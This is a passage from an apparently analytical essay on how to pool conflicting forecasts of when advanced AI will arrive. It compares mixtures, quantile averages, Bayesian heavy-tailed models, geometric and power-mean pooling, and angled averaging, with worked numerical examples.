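Economists have run into the same difficulty with the claim that the world's countries form "twin peaks" of rich and poor. Vollmer, Holzmann and Schwaiger (2012) tested it in *Peaks vs. Components*. For 1985, their smoothed curve of income per head has two peaks in dollars and three in log-dollars. For the mid-1990s onward, they found evidence for more than one peak in dollars but only one in log-dollars. They argue that countries shouldn't be grouped by peaks, and they instead count components, the separate curves whose mixture fits the data. Changing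 the axis doesn't change the number of components, provided the component curves are converted too. A pooler who knows which forecaster drew which curve can look for camps directly, as the previous section did, instead of counting peaks.

Neither calendar years nor log-years is the one correct axis. Planners work in calendar years, but forecasters often compare their views by ratio. In a comment on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, one reader placed his own view about halfway between two of theirs "in geometric mean", which is halfway on a log axis. A log axis also needs a starting date, and measuring from 2020 instead of 2027 would change the distribution's shape again.

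The probability of arrival between two given dates is the same on either axis. With log-spreads of 0.7, for example, the mixture gives 11% to the five years from 2036 to 2040. Whether the mixture has two peaks depends partly on how it is charted, so a planner can safely act only on the probabilities for ranges of dates.

### Mixing forecasters' published curves

The published curves are much wider than those of the invented camps, and this width matters more than the distance between their medians. Measured from 2026, the medians of Kokotajlo, Patel, Alexander, Ord and Erdil are about 4, 6, 8, 12 and 19 years away. The calculation here approximates all five curves as lognormals with a log-spread of 1.25, which is roughly what Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% points imply if the 90% point is put at 25 years. Ord's range implies about 1.4. Patel and Erdil have no stated range in the comparison, so their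 spreads are guesses. The five curves also describe different milestones, so their mixture isn't a usable forecast. It can only show what happens to the shape when curves this wide are combined.

With any number of forecasters who share a standard deviation σ, the mixture has one peak if all their centres lie within 2σ of one another. To see this, take the logarithm of the mixture's density. Its curvature at any point is

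(V/σ² − 1) / σ²,

where V is the variance of the forecasters' centres, each weighted by its contribution to the density at that point. A set of numbers spanning a range R cannot have a variance above R²/4. If R is at most 2σ, V is at most σ², so the logarithm never bends upward and there can be no dip.

At a log-spread of 1.25, this means that a second peak is possible only if the longest median is more than e^2.5, or about 12, times the shortest. Erdil's median is less than five times Kokotajlo's, so the mixture of the five has one peak, whatever their weights and whether the axis shows years or log-years. The 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had median waits of 4, 13 and 40 years. The longest was ten times the shortest, so with similar log-spreads their mixture would also have had one peak.

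The lognormal is a crude fit, though. It puts Kokotajlo's peak within a year of the start of 2026, when his actual curve peaks in 2028. A rougher check avoids this error by using Kokotajlo's probabilities for each US presidential term, which Forethought gives. He puts 35% on the term that begins in January 2029 and 13% on the next, so his probability falls from about 9% a year to about 3%. If Erdil's curve has the same shape, stretched until its median reaches 2045, it peaks around 2035 at no more than about 3% a year. That is too low to offset the fall in Kokotajlo's curve, so an equal mixture declines from one term to the next.

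This conclusion depends on how unsure Erdil is. If his 80% range ran only from about 2035 to 2065, an equal mixture with Kokotajlo's lognormal curve would begin to show a second peak when plotted in years.

A more demanding test mixes Kokotajlo's forecast with one based on the LEAP panel's median answers for the AGI date. Treated as one lognormal curve, those answers imply a median wait of 24 years and a log-spread of about 0.8. They assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which exaggerates the late peak. Even so, an equally weighted mixture has only one peak. When the mixture is plotted in years, a second peak appears only if the panel's curve gets about three quarters of the weight.

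A forecaster much surer of an early date would produce two peaks more easily. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in February 2025 that AI resembling a new country of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If a pooler takes that literally, the early forecast puts almost no probability after 2030. Mixing it equally with the panel's curve gives a pooled rate that rises from about 0.8% a year at the start of 2031 to 1.4% in 2038. The second peak appears because the early forecaster is so confident, whereas Kokotajlo's long right tail fills the dip in the other mixtures.

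Older forecasts give a similar result. In a review, Epoch AI pooled five models of AI timelines from around 2022 by averaging their probabilities, using weights its staff chose. The pooled chance of arrival was 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100. That is about 1% a year until 2050 and half that for the rest of the century. There is no sign of a late rise, but three dates are too few to rule out a narrow peak.

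FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) allows a better test with current forecasts. It charts fifteen medians, with approximate intervals, for one loosely shared definition, though its compiler admits that the definition fits some of the forecasts poorly.

### Two peaks in one forecaster's curve

Two peaks can also come from a belief that AI will arrive either soon or much later. The usual argument is that AI progress depends on rapid growth in computing power that can't last.

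Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, says that some guests on his podcast put AGI 2 years away and others 20. According to a summary by Web Directions, he thinks AGI either comes fairly soon, perhaps this decade, or becomes much less likely in each later year. He expects better algorithms to become the main source of progress once the growth in computing power reaches its limits after 2030.

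That argument alone doesn't produce a second peak. Let h be the yearly chance of arrival, given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet. The density f then changes at the relative rate

f′/f = h′/h − h.

The density rises only when the yearly chance, h, grows each year by a percentage larger than h itself. If h drops after 2030 and stays low, the density drops with it and keeps falling. This gives one peak and a long tail, which is also the shape Patel endorses. A late peak requires h to recover. If h had fallen to 2%, for example, it would have to grow by more than 2% a year.

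Whether the density rises again depends on what the forecaster thinks is missing. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and believes that otherwise AGI needs one breakthrough, which has a 5% chance each year of coming after that. The density then falls steadily from 2031. If AGI instead needs two such breakthroughs, one after the other, arrival is very unlikely in the early 2030s because both would have to come within a few years. The density then climbs to a second peak around 2051. Epoch AI thinks the very late dates in some of the models it reviewed most likely correspond to futures that need several unforeseen breakthroughs, the kind of belief that would produce a second peak.

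A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods are enough will include both possibilities in a single curve. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes several questions that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it 15 to 25 years from now. One is whether training AI on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, also makes it better at open-ended work, such as running a business. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at coding and remain mediocre at open-ended work.

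The case for a slowdown around 2030 depends on the supply of chips. Wiblin estimates that available computing power grows about threefold a year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. AI companies have outpaced that 20% partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles. He argues that by 2030 they will be using so much of the world's output that they can't keep expanding this way. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, when he recorded the episode, which suggests that chips are already scarce.

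AI progress itself had not slowed by then, and Wiblin had shortened his own timeline by about a year. He also allows that something new could keep progress going after 2030, in which case the yearly chance might never drop. Uncertainty about when progress will slow also weakens the dip, because a forecaster who thinks the limit could come at any time between 2028 and 2036 has to average over those dates. A dip that would be sharp for any one date then becomes shallow or disappears.

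## Deciding what the disagreement means

A pooler who finds two camps far apart still needs to know why the forecasters differ before choosing an average. In the worked example, the gap between the camps makes up 55% of the mixture's variance and none of the quantile average's, so the choice of average determines whether the pooled forecast includes that gap.

The camps may disagree about how AI develops. The short camp might think today's methods are enough, while the long camp thinks an essential ingredient is missing. If one camp is roughly right and the pooler can't tell which, the gap between their forecasts reflects uncertainty about the world. AI will then probably arrive either around 2030 or around the middle of the century, and a mixture of the forecasts keeps both possibilities.

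The forecasts may instead be noisy estimates of one quantity, like ship passengers' guesses of the distance to a lighthouse. Some guess too low and others too high, so averaging the guesses cancels much of the error. Someone who pooled them into an even chance of the lighthouse being near or far would be mistaking the passengers' errors for evidence that it could be in either place.

Howerton and colleagues argue that this distinction should determine which rule to use when there is no track record to go by. In their account, the mixture treats each forecast as a possible outcome, while the quantile average treats each as a noisy sample from a single underlying distribution. Their concern is with decisions that must be made before there is data to test the rules, and people planning for AI are in the same position. They warn that misusing the mixture exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes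 and can prompt needlessly drastic action, while misusing the quantile average can leave decision-makers unprepared.

### A demonstration with simulated epidemics

To illustrate the principle, Howerton and colleagues simulated a disease spreading through 1,000 people, none of them immune at the start. Four models each forecast the total number of infections over 52 weeks and the number of new infections in the worst week. Each model assumed a different average transmission rate and let the rate vary around that average.

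In the most revealing version, the models also differed on immunity. In two, immunity lasts, so nobody catches the disease twice and total infections cannot pass 1,000. In the other two, it wears off after 26 weeks on average, and the disease either dies out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections, or keeps circulating and causes 1,500 to 2,000.

Howerton and colleagues pooled the four forecasts with equal weights and tested the pools against simulated outcomes. They simulated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten possible truths, which combined five transmission rates (the four models' own averages and the mean of those four) with either lasting or fading immunity. They then used a standard measure to score how well each pooled curve predicted the outcomes.

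For total infections, the mixture scored better on 84% of outcomes. It had one peak between 500 and 1,000 infections and another between 1,500 and 2,000. The quantile average also had more than one peak, because some of the individual forecasts did, but its second peak was between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between the mixture's two peaks. At a given probability level, one model might give 900 infections and another 1,700, and the average would be 1,300, which fits neither kind of epidemic.

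The result was different for the worst week. The largest wave comes before immunity has had time to fade, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. The quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes overall, and on 71% when the true rate was the mean of the models' rates. It therefore probably did better on only about half of outcomes when one of the models had the true rate.

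The simulations illustrate the principle more than they test it. Every simulated truth used a transmission rate and a kind of immunity within the range that the models covered, and Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that real outcomes are unlikely to fall so neatly within that range. Counting wins also ignores how large they were.

Still, the better pooling rule changed with the question, even though the forecasters were the same. AI camps could likewise hold rival accounts of one milestone and differ only by degree about another. For example, an automated coder might arrive before a chip shortage matters, while full automation of labour might come after. The choice of rule also mattered much less when every model allowed for both kinds of immunity. Similarly, forecasters with very wide curves, such as Kokotajlo, have already done some of the pooling by including the other side's view in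 their own forecasts.

### Treating the forecasts as evidence

Statisticians have a more general way to approach the problem. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler considers a decision-maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and has to turn their distributions into one. A Bayesian decision-maker treats the experts' reports as data:

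p(x | reports) ∝ p(x) × p(reports | x)

Here p(x) is what the decision-maker believed about the wait x before asking anyone. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability of getting these reports if the true wait is x. To write it down, the pooler has to specify how forecasters make mistakes. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes the Bayesian approach as the normative framework for pooling, but notes that people use it less than simple averages because the likelihood is hard to determine. Even a crude likelihood shows the assumptions behind each average.

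The two camps have medians of 4 and 25 years. If the pooler had no prior view and each median misses the truth by an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic axis, the pooled forecast is the product of two bell curves. That product is a single bell curve centred on ten years, with a log-spread of 0.5/√2, or 0.35. Its 90% range is 5.6 to 17.9 years, and it puts 45% of the probability on 2036 to 2040, where even the quantile average puts only 30%.

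If the errors were independent and of that size, two medians would differ by a factor of six or more only about once in a hundred times. This suggests that either the camps are less accurate than they claim or they differ for some reason other than noise.

The quantile average fits another version of the noise story. If the spread of 0.5 is unpredictability that nobody can remove, and the camps are wrong only about where the curve should be centred, the pooler should average the centres and keep the spread. The quantile average does this in years, which gives a median of 14.5, but 10 is the better centre if forecasters tend to be wrong by a factor instead of by a number of years. The pooler should also allow for error in the average. With only two readings as far apart as 4 and 25 years, that error has a standard deviation of about 0.92 on the log scale, which brings the total log-spread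 to 1.04. Around a centre of 10 years, the 90% range then runs from under 2 years to about 56.

Forty independent forecasters, twenty in each camp, would bring the total back down to about 0.52, close to the quantile average's 0.5. So its narrow curve makes sense only if there are many separate errors to cancel. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. With equally accurate forecasters and a correlation ρ between every pair of errors, n forecasters are worth

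n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Forty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Winkler had earlier built dependence into the Bayesian model itself, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). Members of a camp who share one argument about AI will share its errors too, so a large camp may add little more than one careful member would.

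The mixture comes from a different likelihood. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* assumes that one forecaster gives well-calibrated probabilities using all the available information, that the others add nothing useful, and that the pooler has no idea which one is good, even after seeing their answers. The pooled curve is then the mixture, with each forecaster weighted by the probability of being the good one.

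These are strong assumptions, and a commenter under the post shows what happens when they fail. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. Averaging their probabilities gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter describes a case with the same numbers where the tenth person is right, so the pooler has to know where the numbers came from. In that case, the ten people are estimating the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimates on the sequence's length, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus.

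### When a whole camp could be badly wrong

Bell curves make large errors extremely rare. In the independent-noise calculation, both camps being moderately wrong, with the truth at ten years, is about 29 times as likely as one camp being exactly right and the other being off by a factor of six. The compromise peak follows from the assumption that large errors are this rare, which is doubtful for a camp whose members all rely on one argument. If that argument fails, they could all be wrong by a lot.

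Dennis Lindley addressed this in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), which covers several people who each report a mean and a standard deviation. The usual method assumed bell-curve errors, and he illustrated the advantages of using *t*-distributions, which have heavier tails and so make large errors less surprising. The heaviest-tailed one in common use is the Cauchy distribution. Let y be the distance from the midpoint between the camps on the log axis, with the camps' medians at −a and a. If both camps have Cauchy errors of scale s, the pooled density is proportional to

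1 / [(s² + (y − a)²) × (s² + (y + a)²)].

This curve has two peaks whenever a is greater than s, each at a distance of √(a² − s²) from the midpoint. In the example, a is 0.92. Setting s to 0.34 makes the middle half of the Cauchy errors span the same range as the middle half of the bell curve. The peaks then fall at 4.3 and 23 years, and each is 2.4 times as high as the dip between them. The curve still has two peaks when it is replotted in years.

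*Bayesian surprise* (2017), a statistics blog post, works through the same problem with a prior belief and one surprising observation. If both are bell curves, the answer peaks about halfway between them. If both are Cauchy, it has two peaks. If one is a bell curve and the other is Cauchy, the answer stays close to the bell curve and largely ignores the heavier-tailed source. The same choices produce very different forecasts from the two AI camps:

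| What the pooler assumes | Peaks of the pooled curve (log axis) |
|---|---|
| Both camps have bell-curve errors | 10 years |
| One camp is right, with equal chances | 4 and 25 years |
| Both camps have Cauchy errors | 4.3 and 23 years |
| Only the long camp has Cauchy errors | 5.5 years |
| Only the short camp has Cauchy errors | 18 years |

Some *t*-distributions have tails between those of the Cauchy distribution and the bell curve. A number ν, called the degrees of freedom, sets how thick the tails are. The Cauchy has ν = 1, and the tails get thinner as ν rises. Two sources produce two peaks only if a is greater than s√ν. If the middle half of each curve stays the same as ν changes, the camps produce two peaks at ν = 3 but only one at ν = 5. Nobody could tell from a pair of forecasts which of these values is correct.

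The theory behind these results is firmest for simple problems. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), review proofs that a heavy-tailed model ends up rejecting some of the conflicting sources as the conflict grows without limit. They caution that the results do not cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. Someone pooling AI forecasts therefore can't take a ready-made formula from this work, but can usefully ask whether one of the camps could be badly wrong as a group.

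### Forecasters who know different things

Both the mixture and the quantile average keep the pooled probability of arrival by a given date between the forecasters' lowest and highest estimates. That can be a mistake when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an event starts with a probability of 50%, and two experts find independent evidence that lowers their estimates to 25%. Each piece of evidence is three to one against the event, so together they are nine to one against it, and the combined probability is 10%. If the event had started at 10% and each expert had raised it to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

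*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) gives the example of an insurer who knows that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, and wants the figure for a 42-year-old travelling salesman. The two percentages aren't enough to determine it, because the insurer also needs to know how the two rates vary together across the population.

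They define an expert as someone who shares the decision-maker's view of the world but knows more, so the decision-maker would adopt that person's probability unchanged if it were the only one available. They then prove that, with two such experts, no mixture that gives both of them positive weight is coherent unless they always agree.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let P₁ and P₂ be the experts' probabilities, which the decision-maker doesn't yet know, and suppose she plans to combine them as w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, with positive weights that add up to 1. Since she would adopt P₁ on its own, the combination must average out to P₁ over all the cases where the first expert reports P₁. That is possible only if P₂ also averages out to P₁ in those cases. By the same argument, P₁ averages out to P₂ whenever the second expert reports P₂. It follows that

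E(P₁²) = E(P₁P₂) = E(P₂²), and so E[(P₁ − P₂)²] = 0.

The expected squared difference is zero, so the experts can never disagree.

This rules out the mixture for people who reason alike from different evidence, but the AI camps don't fit that description well. Most of their members can see the same benchmark results and chip figures, and they disagree about what those imply. A pooler can't adopt both camps' views of the world at once. If she doesn't know which to adopt, she is back in the case where one camp is right and the mixture is coherent. The heads of AI companies are a partial exception, since they may have seen unpublished results. As far as their early dates reflect private evidence, a pooler should treat those dates as new evidence and shift her whole forecast, not just give them a share of the weight.

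### The complaint that neither camp believes the middle date

The quantile average peaks in 2038, and it seems perverse to build a forecast around a year that everyone consulted thinks unlikely.

But the mixture may not match any forecaster's beliefs either. Its 34% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is far from both camps' answers, and each camp would consider the other's peak nearly impossible. If a pool had to match some forecaster's beliefs, it would have to copy one forecast.

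A narrower version of the complaint is harder to answer. The quantile average can give a period more probability than any forecaster does, as it does for 2036 to 2040, whereas the mixture cannot. Anyone who uses the quantile average needs a reason to consider arrival in such a period more likely than every forecaster does.

A single peak between the two camps can make sense if they have made errors in opposite directions. Suppose the short camp has overlooked how hard it will be to keep adding computing power, and the long camp has overlooked how much AI will speed up its own development. If each accepted the other's point, the short camp would move later and the long camp earlier, and they might meet in the late 2030s. Their present doubts about those years would then be weak evidence against them, because the doubts rest on the mistakes.

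The complaint is therefore sound if the camps hold rival accounts and weak if they are making opposite errors, and it gives no help in telling which is happening. (Planners have a separate reason to care when every forecaster agrees that a period is unlikely.)

### What the pooled curve stands for

People disagree over the two averages partly because they want different things from a pooled curve. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) focuses on both forming consensus beliefs and using experts, and the curve has a different role in each.

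For a ministry or foundation, the curve should represent what it believes after hearing the forecasters. The Bayesian treatment applies directly, and a camp's weight should be the probability that the camp is right. Fifty people who repeat one argument need not get more weight than five who make a different one. If the ministry knows something that the experts don't, it can also count itself as one more source, as Dawid and colleagues suggest.

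A survey organiser may only want to describe opinion. The mixture with equal weights then shows the dates you would get by repeatedly picking a respondent at random and drawing a date from that person's curve. Two peaks in the mixture don't imply that either camp is likely to be right. A camp has a weight of 50% if half the respondents belong to it.

Someone else may want to know what forecasters will think after more evidence and argument. If the camps hold rival accounts, evidence should eventually favour one of them, and the later consensus should be near either 4 years or 25. The average of the possible later consensus forecasts, weighted by their probability, equals today's mixture. If the camps are making opposite errors, discussion should bring them together in the middle, and today's quantile average is a reasonable guess at where they will meet.

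The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts has narrowed since 2023, as one would expect if each had made some mistakes that the other avoided. This is only weak evidence that they did, because Kokotajlo changed his milestone during that time and forecasters also converge when they read one another's work.

### Either-or disputes and matters of degree

To apply the distinction to AI, a pooler can ask, for each point the camps disagree on, whether a value between theirs is possible and would lead to a date between theirs. If so, and if the middle value is at least as plausible as the extremes, the dispute is a matter of degree and favours middle dates.

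Limits on computing power mostly pass this test. Suppose computing power triples each year for four years, then grows by only 20% a year. The 20% is Wiblin's figure for the machines that print advanced chips, and it is a harsh assumption because chips themselves also improve. If one forecaster thinks the milestone needs 100 times today's computing power and another thinks 1,000 times, the first will expect it in 5.2 years and the second in 17.8. The middle requirement on a log scale, 316 times, gives 11.5 years, which is exactly the average of their dates.

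The timing of the slowdown works similarly. If the milestone needs 1,000 times today's computing power, arrival is 17.8 years away if the slowdown comes after four years, 12.8 if it comes after five, and 7.7 if it comes after six. A modest disagreement about when growth will slow can therefore produce a large gap between dates, even when the values in between are plausible.

Feedback from AI research is closer to an either-or dispute. The question is whether AI that speeds up AI research can keep its own progress accelerating. As a rough model, suppose each gain in research ability leads to a further gain r times as large. When r is below 1, the gains eventually add up to

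1 / (1 − r)

times the original. An r of 0.5 doubles the original gain, and an r of 0.8 multiplies it by five. At 1 or above, the gains keep adding up until something else, such as a lack of chips, stops them. Two people who put r at 0.5 and 0.6 differ by degree. Two who put it at 0.5 and 1.1 expect different kinds of future, and averaging their dates could describe a course of events that no value of r would produce. Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviews suggest that researchers at frontier laboratories and academics often fall on different sides of this question. The divide would still be blurred in practice if r starts below 1 and rises as AI takes over more kinds of research.

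The clearest either-or dispute may be whether today's methods lack something essential. It resembles the disagreement over immunity in the simulated epidemics, where half the models included a process the other half left out. But partial answers are possible here too. Training on tasks with checkable answers might help somewhat with open-ended work, and the missing piece might be small.

Slow adoption is mainly a matter of degree, though a legal ban would be an exception. Firms and regulators can take anywhere from two to twenty years to make use of a new system, and industries will move at different speeds, so errors about the delay can cancel out. Adoption matters only for some milestones. It can delay the automation of most jobs by decades without delaying when AI could do them. If only one camp has allowed for adoption, the camps are probably forecasting different events, and neither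 average is appropriate.

Most real disagreements will combine both kinds. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts may fall into subsets with similar assumptions, and may need one pooling rule within each subset and another across subsets. For AI, this could mean averaging dates among people who share assumptions, then mixing the groups' forecasts.

A pooler who does this should also allow for the possibility that every account on the list is wrong. Suppose she gives each camp in the worked example 40% of the weight and gives the remaining 20% to a broad lognormal curve, with a median of ten years and a log-spread of 1, to represent explanations nobody has proposed. The early peak remains, but the late peak goes from about 30% higher than the dip to only 2% higher.

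## Choosing among the other pooling rules

Other pooling rules give forecasts that lie between those of the mixture and the quantile average, or that differ from both. The table shows the results of several of these rules for the worked example. The camps have equal weight except in the two rows for the median, and peaks are counted on an axis of calendar years.

| Rule | Peaks | Arrival by end of 2031 |
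|---|---|---|
| Median of 51 short-camp and 49 long-camp forecasts | early 2030 | 67% |
| Median of 49 short-camp and 51 long-camp forecasts | mid-2046 | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of densities | autumn 2034 | 8% |
| Power mean of densities, power ½ | early 2030 | 30% |
| Averaging at an angle of 80° | spring 2035 | 15% |
| Two-stage pooling | early 2030 and early 2046 | 34% |

### The median

Suppose 51 forecasters share the short camp's curve and 49 share the long camp's. At any date, the middle probability comes from the short camp, so the median forecast is the short camp's curve. If two people switch to the long camp, the median becomes the long camp's curve, and the pooled chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 67% to less than 0.1%.

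Taking the median of the forecasters' probabilities gives the same pooled curve as taking the median of their dates, provided the number of forecasters is odd. With 101 forecasters, the median probability for a date x is at least u if 51 or more of them give at least u to arrival by x. Those are the same people whose date for level u is no later than x, so the median date for u is no later than x either. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* establishes this equivalence under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng extend it to medians taken along sloping lines.

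If an even number of forecasters split equally between the camps, the original problem returns. When one of the two people has changed sides, each camp has 50 members, so the two middle forecasts come from different camps. These are usually averaged. Averaging their probabilities gives the mixture, with a 34% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, while averaging their dates gives the quantile average, with a 1.7% chance.

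The median is useful when forecasters form one broad group with a few extreme answers, because an answer of "a million years" counts no more than an answer of "sixty". The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths from many teams, used the median from July 2020 to November 2021.

Trimming is a milder version, in which the pooler drops an equal number of the highest and lowest probabilities at each date and averages the rest. With 51 short-camp and 49 long-camp forecasters, trimming does little about the split until it has removed nearly everyone. Dropping 25 from each end leaves 26 and 24, almost the original mixture. Dropping 40 leaves 11 and 9. Even dropping 48 leaves 3 and 1, which puts 75% of the weight on the short camp and still lets both peaks survive.

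### The geometric mean of densities

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the forecasters' densities instead of adding them. For two camps, with weight w on the short one,

f(y) ∝ f₁(y)^w × f₂(y)^(1−w).

The result then has to be rescaled so that its total probability is 1. If both densities are bell curves with standard deviation σ, centred at μ₁ and μ₂, the exponents add up to

−[w(y − μ₁)² + (1 − w)(y − μ₂)²] / 2σ².

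Completing the square turns this into

−(y − m)² / 2σ² − w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ², where m = wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂.

The last term doesn't involve y, so rescaling removes it. The result is a bell curve centred on m with the same standard deviation as the camps. It has one peak however far apart the camps are, and changing the weights only moves the peak.

On the log-year axis, the geometric pool of the two camps in the example is therefore a curve centred on ten years with a log-spread of 0.5. (Multiplying the densities without the exponents, as the previous section did for independent errors, gave the same centre but a log-spread of 0.35.) Averaging the camps' quantiles on the log-year axis gives the same curve as the geometric pool. But averaging the quantiles in years gives a different curve, whereas the geometric pool is the same distribution on any axis.

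In calendar years, the pool peaks in autumn 2034. It gives a 33% chance of arrival in 2036–2040, more than three times as much as either camp. At a wait of ten years, both camps give arrival the same density, about 1.5% a year, but the pool gives 8%. This is because the product of the camps' densities is small everywhere. It totals only 0.19, so every value has to be multiplied by 5.4 to bring the total to 1.

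Logarithmic pooling is attractive because it gives the same result whether the pooler updates on shared evidence before or after pooling. If forecasters agree on how likely some new evidence would be for each arrival date y, they each multiply their density by the same function L(y). Since the weights add up to 1, this multiplies the pool by L(y) too. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports that logarithmic pooling is the only method with this property among those that use just the forecasters' densities at each date. A mixture with fixed weights lacks it, because evidence that favours one camp should also raise that camp's weight.

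The method also gives every forecaster a veto. Anyone who puts zero probability on every date after 2030 removes those dates from the pooled forecast. That makes sense if forecasters rule out dates only when they have conclusive evidence, but it is dangerous when some of them are merely overconfident.

### When the geometric mean keeps two peaks

A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward. Such densities have one peak and fairly light tails (*Maximum likelihood estimation of a multidimensional log-concave density*, 2008). The logarithm of a geometric pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' log-densities, plus a constant, so the pool is log-concave if every forecaster's density is. According to *LLM-Prior* (2025), Carvalho and colleagues proved that geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, is the only method that always preserves log-concavity.

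Lognormal curves aren't log-concave when plotted in years, but they are on the log axis, where they become bell curves. The guarantee of a single peak therefore applies on the log axis. With heavier tails it can fail. With the camps again at −a and a on the log axis, and a Cauchy curve of scale s for each, the equally weighted geometric pool is proportional to the square root of the previous section's pooled density for Cauchy errors. The product in that density's denominator expands to

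y⁴ + 2(s² − a²)y² + (a² + s²)²,

which is smallest at y² = a² − s² whenever a is greater than s. The pool then has two peaks, in the same places as before, because taking a square root doesn't move a peak. It does make them lower. With the same values of a and s, each peak is about 1.5 times as high as the dip instead of 2.4 times.

The borderline case is the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. Between the short camp's centre at 4 years and the long camp's at 25, the short camp's log-density falls with time as fast as the long camp's rises, so the equally weighted pool is flat there on the log axis. A geometric pool of the same two camps can therefore have one peak, a plateau or two peaks, depending on the shape of the tails, which forecasters rarely think about when they state three points on a curve.

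Another method with a similar name takes each forecaster's probability p of arrival by a given date and averages the log-odds across forecasters, where the odds are p/(1 − p). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a Bayesian justification for weighted averages of log-odds when experts forecast a yes-or-no outcome that they all initially considered an even bet. With equal weights, this method gives a 3.5% probability of arrival by the end of 2031, compared with 8.3% from the geometric pool of densities. Because the two methods can give such different answers, anyone who reports a "logarithmic" pool needs to say which one they used.

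### Power means between the two

The mixture takes the arithmetic mean of the densities, and logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean. Both belong to a family with one adjustable power, r:

f(y) ∝ [½f₁(y)^r + ½f₂(y)^r]^(1/r).

Setting the power r to 1 gives the mixture, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. A very large r gives the higher of the two densities at each date, and a very negative r gives the lower.

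Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, plot the whole range for two bell curves centred at −3.5 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1.8. At low powers, the pooled probability is concentrated between the centres. As the power rises, it spreads out and splits into two peaks.

The power at which it splits follows from the 2σ rule. A bell curve raised to the power r is still a bell curve, but its standard deviation becomes σ/√r. The outer power, 1/r, changes heights without moving peaks. The pool therefore has two peaks only if the gap between the centres is more than 2σ/√r, or

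r > (2σ / gap)².

The power needed is about 0.26 for the curves that Razafindralambo and colleagues plotted. For the two camps, it is 0.30 on the log axis. The late peak needs a power of about 0.60 in calendar years, for the same reason that it is harder to see on that axis in the mixture.

A power of ½ is easy to interpret. Squaring ½√f₁ + ½√f₂ gives

¼f₁ + ¼f₂ + ½√(f₁f₂).

After rescaling, this is a mixture that gives 42% of the weight to each camp's forecast and 16% to their geometric pool, which acts as a compromise forecast. The compromise has enough weight to fill the dip in calendar years, leaving an early peak and a long shoulder. This mixture would suit someone who thinks one camp is probably right but wants to allow for the possibility that the camps made opposite errors.

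Razafindralambo and colleagues also prove that powers from 0 to 1 are reliable in the sense that, whatever date turns out to be correct, the logarithm of the pooled density there is at least as high as the average of the forecasters' log-densities. This holds because, for these powers, the power mean is never below the geometric mean, whose logarithm is that average. The power mean is also never above the arithmetic mean, so its total before rescaling is at most 1, and rescaling the total to 1 cannot lower the density.

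The guarantee fails outside that range. In the two-camp example, if the pooler takes the higher density at each date, the total before rescaling is 1.93, so rescaling cuts the density at ten years from the 1.5% a year that both camps give to 0.8%. If she takes the lower density, the pool gives 0.36% a year at four years, the short camp's median, while the geometric mean of the camps' densities there is 0.69%.

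The theorem compares the pool with the average forecaster, so it doesn't show which power between 0 and 1 to choose. In the example, the geometric pool's density is 5.4 times the geometric mean of the camps' densities at every date. The mixture's density is 14 times that mean at four years but equal to it at ten. Experiments with image and text classifiers don't settle the choice either, because the best power was between 0.3 and 0.5 for pictures of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and slightly above 1 for everyday images.

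### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng proposed a different way to move between the two main rules. Instead of averaging vertically or horizontally on a chart of cumulative probability, their method averages along parallel lines that slope downward at an angle θ from the horizontal. Each line crosses each forecaster's curve once. The pooler averages the dates of those crossings and also their probabilities, which gives one point on the pooled curve:

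F(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(xᵢ).

Repeating this for many parallel lines traces out the rest. An angle of 0° gives the quantile average and 90° gives the mixture. The mean is the same at every angle. A sloping line crosses a flat stretch of a curve only once, so the method, unlike the quantile average, can handle forecasts that level off.

Their formula for the pooled density simplifies if t stands for the steepness of the lines, in probability per year:

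1 / (f + t) = Σ wᵢ / (fᵢ + t).

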